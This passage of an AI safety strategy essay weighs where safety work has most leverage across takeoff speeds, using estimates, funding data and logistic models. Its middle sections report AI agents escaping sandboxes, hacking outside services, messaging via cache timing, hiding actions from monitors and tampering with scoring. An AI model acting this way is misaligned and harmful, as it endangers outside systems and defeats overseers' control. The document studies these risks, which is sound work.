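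Forethought's paper identifies several kinds of work that people should not put off, including work on problems that arrive before AI can help solve them. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, and would then control the more capable AI that came later. The risk of AI takeover is another such problem, because people have to make the first AI research systems trustworthy before they can rely on them for the rest of the work.

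Other opportunities are available only early on. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may still apply when AI is much more capable. The United States and China might agree in advance that whichever develops superintelligence first will share its benefits, because most countries would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. Once one side has won, the winner no longer has a reason to sign such an agreement. A third kind of work has to start early because it takes years, such as negotiating treaties and teaching future decision-makers enough to understand the choices they will face.

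Finally, work today can make AI useful sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data, writing clear research questions and removing rules that would keep governments from using AI for advice. During rapid change, getting help a few months earlier could matter a lot. They would postpone work on problems that will probably arise late, such as advanced nanotechnology, though they still want a few people to become experts in them.

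This suggests that a safety researcher preparing for a slower takeoff should concentrate on what AI systems doing research will later need from people. One example is tests for faults that nobody can yet measure, since Anthropic's agents could do nothing without tests. Another is better ways of judging AI-written research, which people need before they can safely hand the research over to AI.

### The debate over careful iteration

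In 2025 Wentworth argued with Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, about whether iteration could succeed even under very favorable conditions. Harms had proposed building corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it and shut it down. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* he imagines a human-level AI that is nearly but not quite corrigible. Its overseers are cautious and highly competent, they can read its reasoning, and they control how many copies run and how fast. Wentworth was sure that the overseers couldn't keep correcting the AI until it was fully corrigible. Harms also thought they would probably fail, but he gave them some chance of success.

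Harms grouped the dangers into three and estimated the chance that each would ruin the project: 25 percent for a sudden jump in ability, 50 percent for deception or hidden problems, and 70 percent for confusion about what corrigibility really means. Treating them as independent, he put the chance of success at 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. He described these figures as thinking out loud.

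Wentworth replied that training can reward an AI for appearing to search its own mind for bad intentions, but can't directly reward it for doing so. Pretending may well be easier, and models already invent explanations of how they reached their answers. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A student who passes harder and harder tests with the teacher out of the room might still not understand algebra, but each pass is evidence that they do. Overseers could likewise watch how an AI behaves when it believes nobody is watching. Wentworth answered that people who rely on indirect measurements like these are usually measuring something other than what they think. He thought fields that can't get around this problem mostly make no progress or fake progress.

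The exchange did not settle the disagreement over how much an AI's good behavior reveals about what is going on inside it. But Harms's numbers help clarify the case for slower takeoff. Removing the danger of a sudden jump would by itself raise his estimate only from 11 percent to 15 percent, because deception and confusion would remain.

The benefit is larger for someone deciding where to work. Suppose a research program could cut the chance that confusion ruins the project from 70 percent to 35. With no danger of a sudden jump, the chance of success would rise from 15 percent to 32.5, a gain of 17.5 points. If a fast takeoff brought a 75 percent chance of a ruinous jump, the same program would add only about 4 points. When several things all have to go right, progress on one is worth more if the others are likely to go right too. This is probably the best reason to think work achieves more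 in a slower takeoff, although it depends on the research being equally useful at both speeds.

### Planning for hopeful cases

Choosing a scenario because work could succeed in it is obviously risky. In an April 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argued that humanity was very likely doomed and warned against planning for "comfortable improbabilities". People who find the likely future hopeless may keep adding assumptions that make their plan work until they are planning for a very unlikely world. If a plan needs a slower takeoff, with a probability of 60 percent, and three other independent conditions, each with a probability of 50 percent, it has only a 7.5 percent chance of applying.

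Yudkowsky proposed that people try to increase the logarithm of the odds of survival, which he called helping humanity "die with dignity". On that measure, doubling the odds counts the same whatever the starting odds. Doubling odds of 1 to 99 raises the chance of survival from 1 percent to about 2 percent, while doubling even odds raises it from 50 percent to about 67 percent, an increase about 17 times as large. If the same work would double the odds in either scenario, a person who wants to maximize expected survival has reason to favor the more hopeful one, but a person who accepts Yudkowsky's measure does not.

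Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with the goal but disliked the attitude. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A good player who is far behind identifies their outs and plays as if one will come. Ladish thought this mindset would keep more people motivated. He told readers not to assume that some convenient scheme will work, and to look for outs if they have none. But he thought it legitimate to work on one thing that any successful plan needs, even if the plan's other requirements probably won't be met.

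Several readers objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who believes only one plan can work may take risks that spoil better plans they never noticed. Another reader doubted that the advice would work for a large group, since a hundred people pursuing their own outs could easily get in one another's way. Ladish had already warned against crazy or violent plans. He replied that too few people were trying to come up with good plans.

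Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, addressed people tempted to assume that alignment is easy because they would be doomed otherwise. She said they should multiply the probability of each case, easy or hard, by the value they could achieve in it, and compare the results. She thought the hard case was likely enough, and her plan for it workable enough, that she should continue with that plan. She gave no figures, and some of her readers thought the evidence already favored the easy case, so other researchers could reach the opposite answer by the same method.

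Present evidence supports giving slower takeoff substantial weight. Yudkowsky's warning about comfortable improbabilities applies better to the assumptions planners often attach to it, such as that companies will use the extra time for safety or that AI researchers will produce trustworthy results. A planner should give each of these assumptions a probability and include it in the estimate of leverage.

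### If slower takeoffs are hopeless too

Another objection is that alignment is so difficult that a few extra years would make little difference. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, understands Yudkowsky to believe that humanity would fail even if it could spend ten years using AGI to study how to align superintelligence. Shlegeris disagrees with that view. Raemon, who is more sympathetic to Yudkowsky, thinks Yudkowsky would still expect failure but would give noticeably better odds of success. On Raemon's account, Yudkowsky doubts that companies would do what is needed to keep their AI under control for ten years. He also thinks alignment requires a kind of difficult philosophical work that companies are not trying to get from AI, and that this work might take more than ten years even with AI's help.

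If no safety work can succeed at any takeoff speed, it makes no difference which speed we prioritize. A planner who gives this a 50 percent chance should halve the estimated value of work in both fast and slower takeoffs, which leaves the comparison between them unchanged. The objection that nothing may work favors prioritizing fast takeoff only if people could solve some problems in a fast takeoff but not in a slower one. It is easier to think of problems that need more time than a fast takeoff allows.

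The objection matters more for the kind of work people choose. Raemon thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that alignment needs philosophical progress that AI can only partly provide and that takes a long time however many researchers there are. Shlegeris replies to people with a much lower estimate that if there is a 15 percent chance that humanity needs a very long time, the best plan may be to work on the other 85 percent of cases. Someone closer to Raemon's view has reason to begin the slow conceptual work now, because any of it finished before takeoff will be available however fast takeoff is.

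## Estimating how much safety work others will do

Work finished before takeoff is worth less if other people would have done it anyway once takeoff began. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued in 2014 that this is much more likely if takeoff is slow. They expected worry about AI to spread through society once AGI was clearly near, until support for safety work matched or exceeded support for work on climate change. People could then do perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as they had done before. Researchers would also know by then what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Many of them would be working at the same time instead of building on one another's results, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the amount of work would more than make up for that.

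A fast takeoff would be over before most of this help arrived. They therefore thought technical researchers should generally concentrate on fast takeoff as a hedge, though they hoped it would not happen.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, Tobias Baumann suggests that companies might do the extra work as more industries use AI. Its failures would become dangerous or expensive, and customers or regulators would force companies to make it safe. A sudden shock, like the Soviet launch of Sputnik, could also increase funding for safety. Donors who care about AI safety have far less to spend than large companies and governments, so in that future they would achieve little by adding to technical work that companies have to do anyway. Baumann thinks they might do better to work on policy or to spread altruistic values among AI researchers.

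He makes two exceptions. Donors should still fund technical work on questions that nobody else would take up, and on problems where ordinary safety techniques stop working once AI passes some level of ability. He says it is unclear how far the second exception applies. This matters a lot because a company could make its current AI very reliable and still have no method that works on a superhuman system.

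### How much more work there would have to be

The argument can hold even if a slower takeoff would bring far less than hundreds of times as much work. Suppose the probability of fast takeoff is 40 percent and that of anything slower is 60 percent. If returns are logarithmic and the stakes and difficulty are equal, fast takeoff is the better target whenever a slower one would bring more than 1.5 times as much total work. But Millidge and others have given reasons to think that work achieves more in a slower takeoff. If a 1 percent increase in work did ten times as much good there, a slower takeoff would have to bring more than 15 times as much work for fast takeoff to be the better target.

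A reader of the 2014 essay asked whether the conclusion depends on how optimistic people are about solving alignment. If success is very unlikely with little work and becomes likely only past some point, extra work might do the most good in the middle of the curve, where total work would be in a slower takeoff. The answer was that this should change the conclusion only modestly. Nobody has a robust argument about how hard alignment is, so such a curve makes sense only if it measures work in doublings, and one more unit is a much smaller part of a doubling when the total is large. For example, suppose doubling the work adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success at 100 units and 10 points at 10,000 units. One extra unit still does about 20 times as much good at 100 units as at 10,000.

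### What companies would leave undone

A single estimate for all safety work is too coarse, because companies will put more effort into some problems than others. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris argued that a safety researcher's job therefore depends on takeoff speed. In a fast takeoff, he argued, the danger of AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it was in 2022, so people who worry about extinction do most of the alignment research, and their job is to solve technical problems. In a slower takeoff, many parts of the alignment problem show up first in ordinary commercial systems, and many more researchers work on them. People who worry about extinction then have to predict which problems those researchers will notice and fix, and look for the ones they will miss.

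Shlegeris had come to think that industry would adopt simple versions of several well-known alignment proposals without prompting. For example, a company with an AI that answers questions would naturally use it to help check the next AI. He now thought the people behind such proposals had contributed more by working out early how far these methods could go than by inventing them.

Wentworth agreed that many problems would appear early in a slower takeoff but, as in his essay on iterative design, he expected companies to train AI until the problems were no longer visible. He and others discussed Facebook's news feed. If the feed shows people too much clickbait, they complain and Facebook changes it. If it shows them only opinions they share, each user is content, and the pressure to change has to come from people who worry about everyone else. If it did some harm that nobody noticed or traced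 back to the feed, nobody would press Facebook to change it. Wentworth thought that a company that keeps fixing visible faults will end up with hidden ones, and that AI takeover would therefore never look much more likely than it did in 2022. One answer was that people who use slightly misaligned AI every day will notice the misalignment, and that small disasters would make the danger clearer.

Greenblatt also questioned whether the problems people can see are the relevant ones. Another participant imagined engineers correcting a self-driving car's behavior with 1,001 separate patches. The car would drive reasonably well most of the time, but the patches wouldn't help anyone working on a different kind of AI.

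Byrnes objected that some work takes a long time no matter how many people join. If a piece of research takes six years and takeoff lasts five, people who join when takeoff starts will not finish it in time. Persuasion can take even longer. Everyone with a supercomputer would have to understand how to avoid a catastrophe and act on it, and scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. Byrnes also pointed out that if one route to AGI is much safer than another, people need to know that long beforehand to steer toward it.

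Some invented numbers illustrate these objections. Suppose others do 100 units of safety work in a fast takeoff, half on faults that customers notice and half on faults that nobody notices. In a slower takeoff they do 5,000 units, but 4,900 of them go to the faults customers notice. Total work is 50 times as large in the slower takeoff, while work on hidden faults only doubles, from 50 units to 100. With the same probabilities as before and logarithmic returns, a unit of work on hidden faults is worth about a third more if it is aimed at fast takeoff. A unit of work on the faults customers notice is worth about 65 times as much if aimed there. A planner therefore needs to forecast others' work on each problem separately.

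### The size of the field

About 1,100 people worked full time for AI safety organizations in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These are rough figures, taken mostly from organizations' websites. They leave out many academics who study safety without belonging to a dedicated organization, and they list 10 technical staff at one university center that had 18. They also include some people who mostly work on other things. Government bodies were small by this count, with about 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

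The headcount shows how much would have to change for Cotton-Barratt and Ord's forecast to come true. The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21 percent a year, which implies they had done about 3,000 person-years of work by 2025. Doing a hundred times as much during a five-year takeoff would take about 60,000 people. If the number of technical staff instead grew from its 2025 level by 40 percent a year, as the whole field did from 2022 to 2025, the total work done by the end of a five-year takeoff would be about three and a half times what it would be if takeoff finished at once. If the number doubled every year, the total would be about ten times as large. Hundreds of times as much work would require either a mobilization far beyond anything so far or AI systems that do most of the work.

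Money has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous alignment research. It also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research.

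Governments and companies have contributed too. Canada and Germany gave 300 million Canadian dollars to Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, which is building an AI system to monitor other AI systems, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports total funding of £27 million for its Alignment Project. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution to the same project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Nvidia has promised British researchers $50 million worth of computing power a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources*.

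These sums are small compared with spending on AI itself. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to the Financial Times, much of it on data centers for AI. That is around 700 times what Coefficient Giving expected to give. The comparison understates total safety spending because it omits what AI companies spend on safety themselves, which they rarely publish. It still shows that safety spending could grow a lot if governments or companies decide they need it.

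Funders can also move quickly. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with the founder to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. But an organization then has to hire people and find useful work for them. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main limit is staff time. It also says that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organizations need time to grow. A three-year takeoff would leave time for both the money and the new researchers to arrive, but in a two-month takeoff the money might arrive in time and the researchers probably would not.

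The next increase may depend on the success of the AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. The projection covers all causes, and nobody has committed the money. A hundredfold increase on Coefficient Giving's 2024 safety budget would take more than 40 percent of the projected annual sum. Stan worries that outside scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on what those companies are worth. If investors lost faith in AI while the technology kept improving, safety work could lose funding when people needed it most.

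Any growth in safety work before takeoff reduces the value of an additional researcher whether takeoff is fast or slow, so it does not make fast takeoff relatively more neglected.

### What companies did after the incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI companies had the kind of visible failures that were supposed to attract more safety work. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed its records and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

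OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which had covered only the work it considered riskiest. AI systems now monitor the reasoning and actions of OpenAI's most capable models during training and testing with tools, and they alert staff to suspicious behavior. If the staff cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

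If a company spends a fixed share of its computing power on monitoring, monitoring grows with the amount of AI, even in a takeoff of a few months. This kind of safety work needs no new hires or grants, so it may be less neglected in a fast takeoff than Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument implies. Shlegeris's guess that companies would use AI to check AI without being persuaded to has held up well.

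In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company cited the current state of alignment research as one reason.

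Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. It had made a larger change before anyone knew about the incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a general effort to strengthen its defenses in early April because its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract skilled attackers and its staff were using far more autonomous agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Most teams had finished by early summer.

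The reassignment shows that a company can redirect many skilled people within weeks, even without a public disaster or a new law to prompt it. But the move was temporary and the engineers mostly protected the company's systems, so the reassignment is weak evidence about how many people would work on alignment in a slower takeoff.

Companies were much slower to notice the incidents than to respond to them. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, an April incident went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident dated from January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, a delay long enough that a fast takeoff could begin and end within it.

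### What governments did

Governments have also acted, though more slowly. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI, which require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. An Illinois law requires audits of AI developers. In September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

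Baumann's forecast was therefore roughly right about the direction and partly right about the cause. Safety did become a commercial and political problem, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. But OpenAI and Anthropic made their largest changes before any regulator forced them to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a briefing in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency." The company said it was raising its standards both because its models were growing more capable and because of the breach. Two companies' behavior over a few months is weak evidence of how they would act if pausing could mean losing the lead.

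### Whether this work reaches the problems behind takeover

Most of the immediate work went into containment, which means keeping AI inside the systems where it is supposed to be. This is relevant to takeover because an AI that cannot leave a test environment has a much harder time seizing control of anything. Companies also have strong reasons to work on containment, since escapes harm outsiders and embarrass the developer.

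But the work of containing even present models is unfinished. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its new defenses, and some escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them. The agents also found a way to message one another by changing the data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A superhuman AI would presumably find more such weaknesses.

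Companies have also studied why their models misbehave. Anthropic suspected that training tasks that reward cheating were part of the cause, so it trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, tampered with the system that scored it and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. During a month-long freeze that spring, the company had flagged more than 10 percent of its training tasks and put them back only after fixing them. Shah had hoped for this kind of work when he predicted that researchers would fix causes instead of symptoms.

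Other results are less encouraging. In the most serious of its four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite a lot of evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic (2026) reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked until the evidence became unambiguous. The company could not find a single root cause for this biased reasoning. Its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

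Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models also did better on a test of biased reasoning that Anthropic had kept out of training. That is good evidence of some real improvement. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their behavior is weaker evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

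Wentworth was therefore too pessimistic about what companies see. Anthropic adjusted the monitor it uses during reinforcement learning so that training would not teach models to evade it. Takeover risk also looks more obvious to companies than it did in 2022. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". But Wentworth was right that ordinary development can hide faults. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its real thinking.

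Greenblatt's doubt is more convincing. In the incidents Anthropic examined, each model acted alone and stuck to its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to avoid oversight. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did coordinate, which is closer to what people fear, but their attack eventually became visible. A model that was lying low, like the one in Yudkowsky's example, would attract none of this attention.

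### What remains neglected if takeoff is slow

Companies will keep getting better at containing and monitoring AIs and at fixing faults that cause embarrassing incidents, and they can spend far more on this than donors can. Research on whether test results predict how an AI will behave in the world is more likely to fall short. Anthropic calls this an open problem, and it added tests for the specific situations behind its incidents only after the incidents had happened. AI agents like those in Anthropic's alignment experiments could multiply the work on known faults, but not on faults that nobody can yet test for.

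Research on alignment methods that would still work on superhuman AI is less neglected than it was in 2025. Resolution plans to use AI to speed up work on alignment theory, and more mathematicians may join the field. But most funding for this research so far comes from philanthropy, and it may take years to produce results. Baumann's second exception applies here because companies can sell their current products without such methods.

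There is also little independent checking of AI companies. METR and Redwood have investigated OpenAI, and METR has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks. Both are small organizations with far less money than the companies they study, and they often depend on those companies for access. Audit laws will create demand for this work but do not provide the training it requires. Someone who learns to audit an AI company now could be useful in a slower takeoff even if thousands of others join later, because newcomers will need teachers and established methods.

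Baumann's mechanism works worst for harms that customers don't mind. A company that replaces its managers with AI and the people who buy its products may both be happy with the result. Neither then has a reason to demand a fix, even if this eventually leads to the loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Agreements between rival developers have a similar weakness, since each company gains from making its own AI more reliable but bears most of the loss from holding back while others go ahead.

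For these problems, a slower takeoff might bring only a few times as much work as a fast one, though this is a guess. If so, neglectedness is only a modest reason to aim the work at fast takeoff, and a moderate advantage in tractability for slower takeoff could outweigh it. The reason to leave ordinary containment to others is much stronger. A donor preparing for a slower takeoff would gain little by paying for a better sandbox for coding agents, because OpenAI and Anthropic will build one anyway. The donor might do more by paying researchers to find out whether an AI that behaves well in a test would still behave well once it was sure the test was over.

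## Testing whether leverage is greatest at intermediate speeds

Safety work is more neglected in a fast takeoff, but it probably has a better chance of succeeding in a slow one. If people have almost no hope in a two-week takeoff, and companies and governments will deal with most of the danger in a twenty-year one, extra work may matter most at speeds in between.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing future suffering, suggested something like this in a 2014 comment on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project. He pointed out that takeoffs don't divide neatly into fast and slow, and thought the best focus might be scenarios in which human-level AI takes over within a few years. But his argument was mostly about probability. He thought a takeoff of months, days or hours was pretty improbable unless something like Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films,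 got control of nuclear weapons. He also thought people who started early might gain an advantage in shaping how society approaches a slow takeoff. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he similarly expects many sectors of society to adapt together to gradual advances, though he doesn't rule out a single project racing ahead.

Evidence from AI companies in 2026 makes it harder to dismiss a takeoff lasting months. The case for prioritizing intermediate speeds therefore has to rest on leverage, and a simple model shows how leverage could support it.

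### Why work might count most at even odds

Suppose the chance of success, P, follows an S-curve as safety work increases. At first extra work barely helps, then it helps a lot, and finally there is little left to gain. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − d)))

Here x is the total amount of work, d is the amount that gives an even chance, and k sets how steep the curve is. The odds of success, P / (1 − P), equal e^(k(x − d)), so each extra unit of work multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^k. The effect on P itself depends on the starting point:

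gain in P from one more unit ≈ k × P × (1 − P)

P × (1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 50 percent and 0.0475 when P is 5 or 95 percent. If k is 0.1, one more unit of work raises P by about 2.5 percentage points from 50 percent, but by only about half a point from 5 or 95 percent. If P is 5 percent in a fast takeoff, 50 percent in an intermediate one and 95 percent in a slow one, a unit of work raises P about five times as much in the intermediate takeoff as in either of the others.

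But under the formula, leverage is highest when the odds are even, which need not happen in a takeoff of one to five years. An optimist might give people a 50 percent chance in a two-month takeoff and a 90 percent chance in a three-year one. By the formula, the optimist should prepare for the two-month takeoff. A pessimist who gives people a 2 percent chance in a two-month takeoff, 10 percent in a three-year one and 50 percent in a fifteen-year one should prepare for the fifteen-year takeoff.

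Greenblatt's plans for different levels of institutional support show how short an intermediate-speed takeoff can be. Plan A involves strong international cooperation and about ten years for a slow, controlled takeoff. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. Under Plan C, one of the two he recommends working toward, the leading company has only two to nine months to use before its rivals catch up. These figures measure lead time, not how long takeoff would last without the extra caution, but the best opportunities in his scheme involve lead times closer to months than to years.

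His estimates also show that the curve alone can't settle the choice. He puts the takeover risk at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, so P × (1 − P) is about 0.07 and 0.19. By the formula, work should achieve almost three times as much under Plan E, but almost nobody would be there to apply the results.

### Counting work in doublings

The formula above assumes that the hundredth unit of work moves people as far along the curve as the thousandth. That is hard to believe when nobody knows even roughly how difficult alignment is. If progress along the curve depends on the logarithm of total work, as the usual argument about diminishing returns suggests, the gain from one more unit also has to be divided by the total, z:

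gain in P from one more unit ≈ k × P × (1 − P) / z

The totals and chances in this example are invented, and k is 1, which means that doubling the work doubles the odds of success:

| | Fast | Intermediate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total safety work, in units | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| P × (1 − P) | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Gain from one more unit | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |

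The intermediate takeoff's advantage over the fast one shrinks from fivefold to about 5 percent, because the fast takeoff has only a fifth as much work. The slow takeoff drops far behind, with about a fiftieth of the gain.

These figures also imply that alignment is harder in a faster takeoff. An even chance of success would take 380 units of work in the fast case, 100 in the intermediate case and 53 in the slow case. This is reasonable if slower takeoffs give researchers more chances to learn from their mistakes. Without this assumption, the intermediate case would look worse. If difficulty were the same at every speed and k were 1, an extra unit of work would always be worth most where the least work was being done, so fast takeoff would be the best target.

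On steeper curves, the value of extra work peaks before P reaches 50 percent. If doubling the work quadruples the odds of success, an extra unit of work is worth most when P is 25 percent. If doubling the work multiplies the odds by eight, the peak is at 33 percent. The peak approaches 50 percent only on an extremely steep curve. The reply about doublings under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay rests on this mathematics. According to the reply, someone might have good grounds for an S-curve on an ordinary scale, but only with a very good understanding of the problem and justified confidence in that understanding.

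A different error, measuring the average effect of work instead of the effect of adding more, can make intermediate speeds look better than they are. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected to a calculation that divided the research community's chance of averting disaster by the number of researchers. Because 500 people would have a lot more than half the chance of 1,000, the commenter argued, one more researcher adds less than the average researcher does. In the invented example, dividing the chance of success by total work gives 0.0025 for the fast takeoff and 0.005 for the intermediate one, which makes the intermediate takeoff look twice as good even though their leverage is nearly equal.

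### How firm the middle's lead is

In general, the intermediate takeoff is the better target if P × (1 − P) divided by total work is larger for it than for the fast takeoff. If P is 5 percent for the fast takeoff and 50 percent for the intermediate one, the intermediate takeoff is the better target when its total work is less than about 5.3 times that of the fast takeoff.

The earlier count of about 600 technical researchers and 3,000 person-years of past work gives a rough estimate of the first ratio. If the number of researchers grew by 40 percent a year during a three-year takeoff, the total person-years of work would be about twice as large as if takeoff finished at once. If the number of researchers doubled every year, the total would be about three times as large. Both figures are below 5.3, so the intermediate takeoff would be the better target by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.6.

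AI labor could cancel the intermediate takeoff's advantage, but AI systems would have to do roughly 7,000 to 10,000 more person-years of useful safety research in the three-year takeoff than in the fast one. That is not much for a company running a million AI researchers, provided people can tell which results to trust.

The chances of success matter at least as much, and nobody knows them well. Based on the table's totals, the intermediate takeoff leads by a factor of five if the chance of success in a fast takeoff is 1 percent, but the fast takeoff leads by a factor of 1.8 if that chance is 10 percent. We currently have no evidence that could show which of these two estimates is closer to the truth.

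The probability of each speed could also change which one comes out ahead. The invented estimate used earlier, in which the research feedback loop had an even chance of sustaining itself, gave 40 percent to fast takeoff and 37.5 percent to intermediate takeoff. Multiplying by those probabilities puts fast takeoff ahead by about 1 percent. The more skeptical version, with 25 percent for fast takeoff and 44 percent for intermediate, puts intermediate takeoff ahead by a factor of 1.8.

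### Even odds that work cannot change

A 50 percent chance of success can describe two different situations. In one, the problem is about as hard as the field can manage, so a little more work could easily decide the outcome. In the other, a planner thinks it equally likely that companies' ordinary methods will be enough and that nothing people could do in three years would be enough. Extra work would not change the outcome in either of those cases.

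Most people's uncertainty about alignment is probably a mixture of cases. Suppose a planner thinks that in an intermediate takeoff there is a 40 percent chance that alignment is easy, a 40 percent chance that it is hopeless, and a 20 percent chance that success depends on how much work people do, with even odds if it does. The overall chance of success is 50 percent, but extra work matters only in the third case. P × (1 − P) is 0.25 in that case and averages 0.05 across all three. A fast takeoff with a 5 percent chance of success on an ordinary S-curve has about the same value, so the intermediate takeoff has no advantage even before dividing by the total amount of work.

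*Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid AI takeover, is more hopeful about what work can change. It argues that the situation could still go many ways and that humanity is not stuck at the bottom of the logistic curve, so every improvement helps. It also argues that luck could be enough. If so, a fast takeoff might not be nearly lost, and by the calculation above, it would be the better target if its chance of success were 10 percent rather than 5. But the more the outcome depends on luck, the less any work can change it, so a planner needs some reason to think that a particular project would make a difference.

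It would help to ask researchers to estimate, for each takeoff speed, the chance of success with the amount of work they expect and with twice that amount. Suppose they answered 50 and 52 percent for a three-year takeoff, and 5 and 9 percent for a two-month takeoff. Doubling the work would then help more in the two-month takeoff, even though success there is less likely.

### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

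Forethought's January 2026 note on timelines is the most detailed attempt to estimate whether leverage peaks in the middle. It considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, a current leading company in the United States very likely reaches human-level AI first, and better software then accelerates progress quickly. Most governments and industries have made little use of AI, and no binding international agreements cover it. People have little time to put controlled, human-level AI to work before superintelligence arrives. By 2035, society has had years to adapt, other companies may have overtaken today's leaders, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower still, and human-level AI might do a lot of useful work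 before superintelligence arrives.

The note separates two ways to improve the future:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

For example, suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60 percent, and a future without takeover is worth 0.3 on a scale where 1 is about the best possible. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.003. Raising the value of a future without takeover by 0.01, perhaps by making a coup less likely, is worth 0.006.

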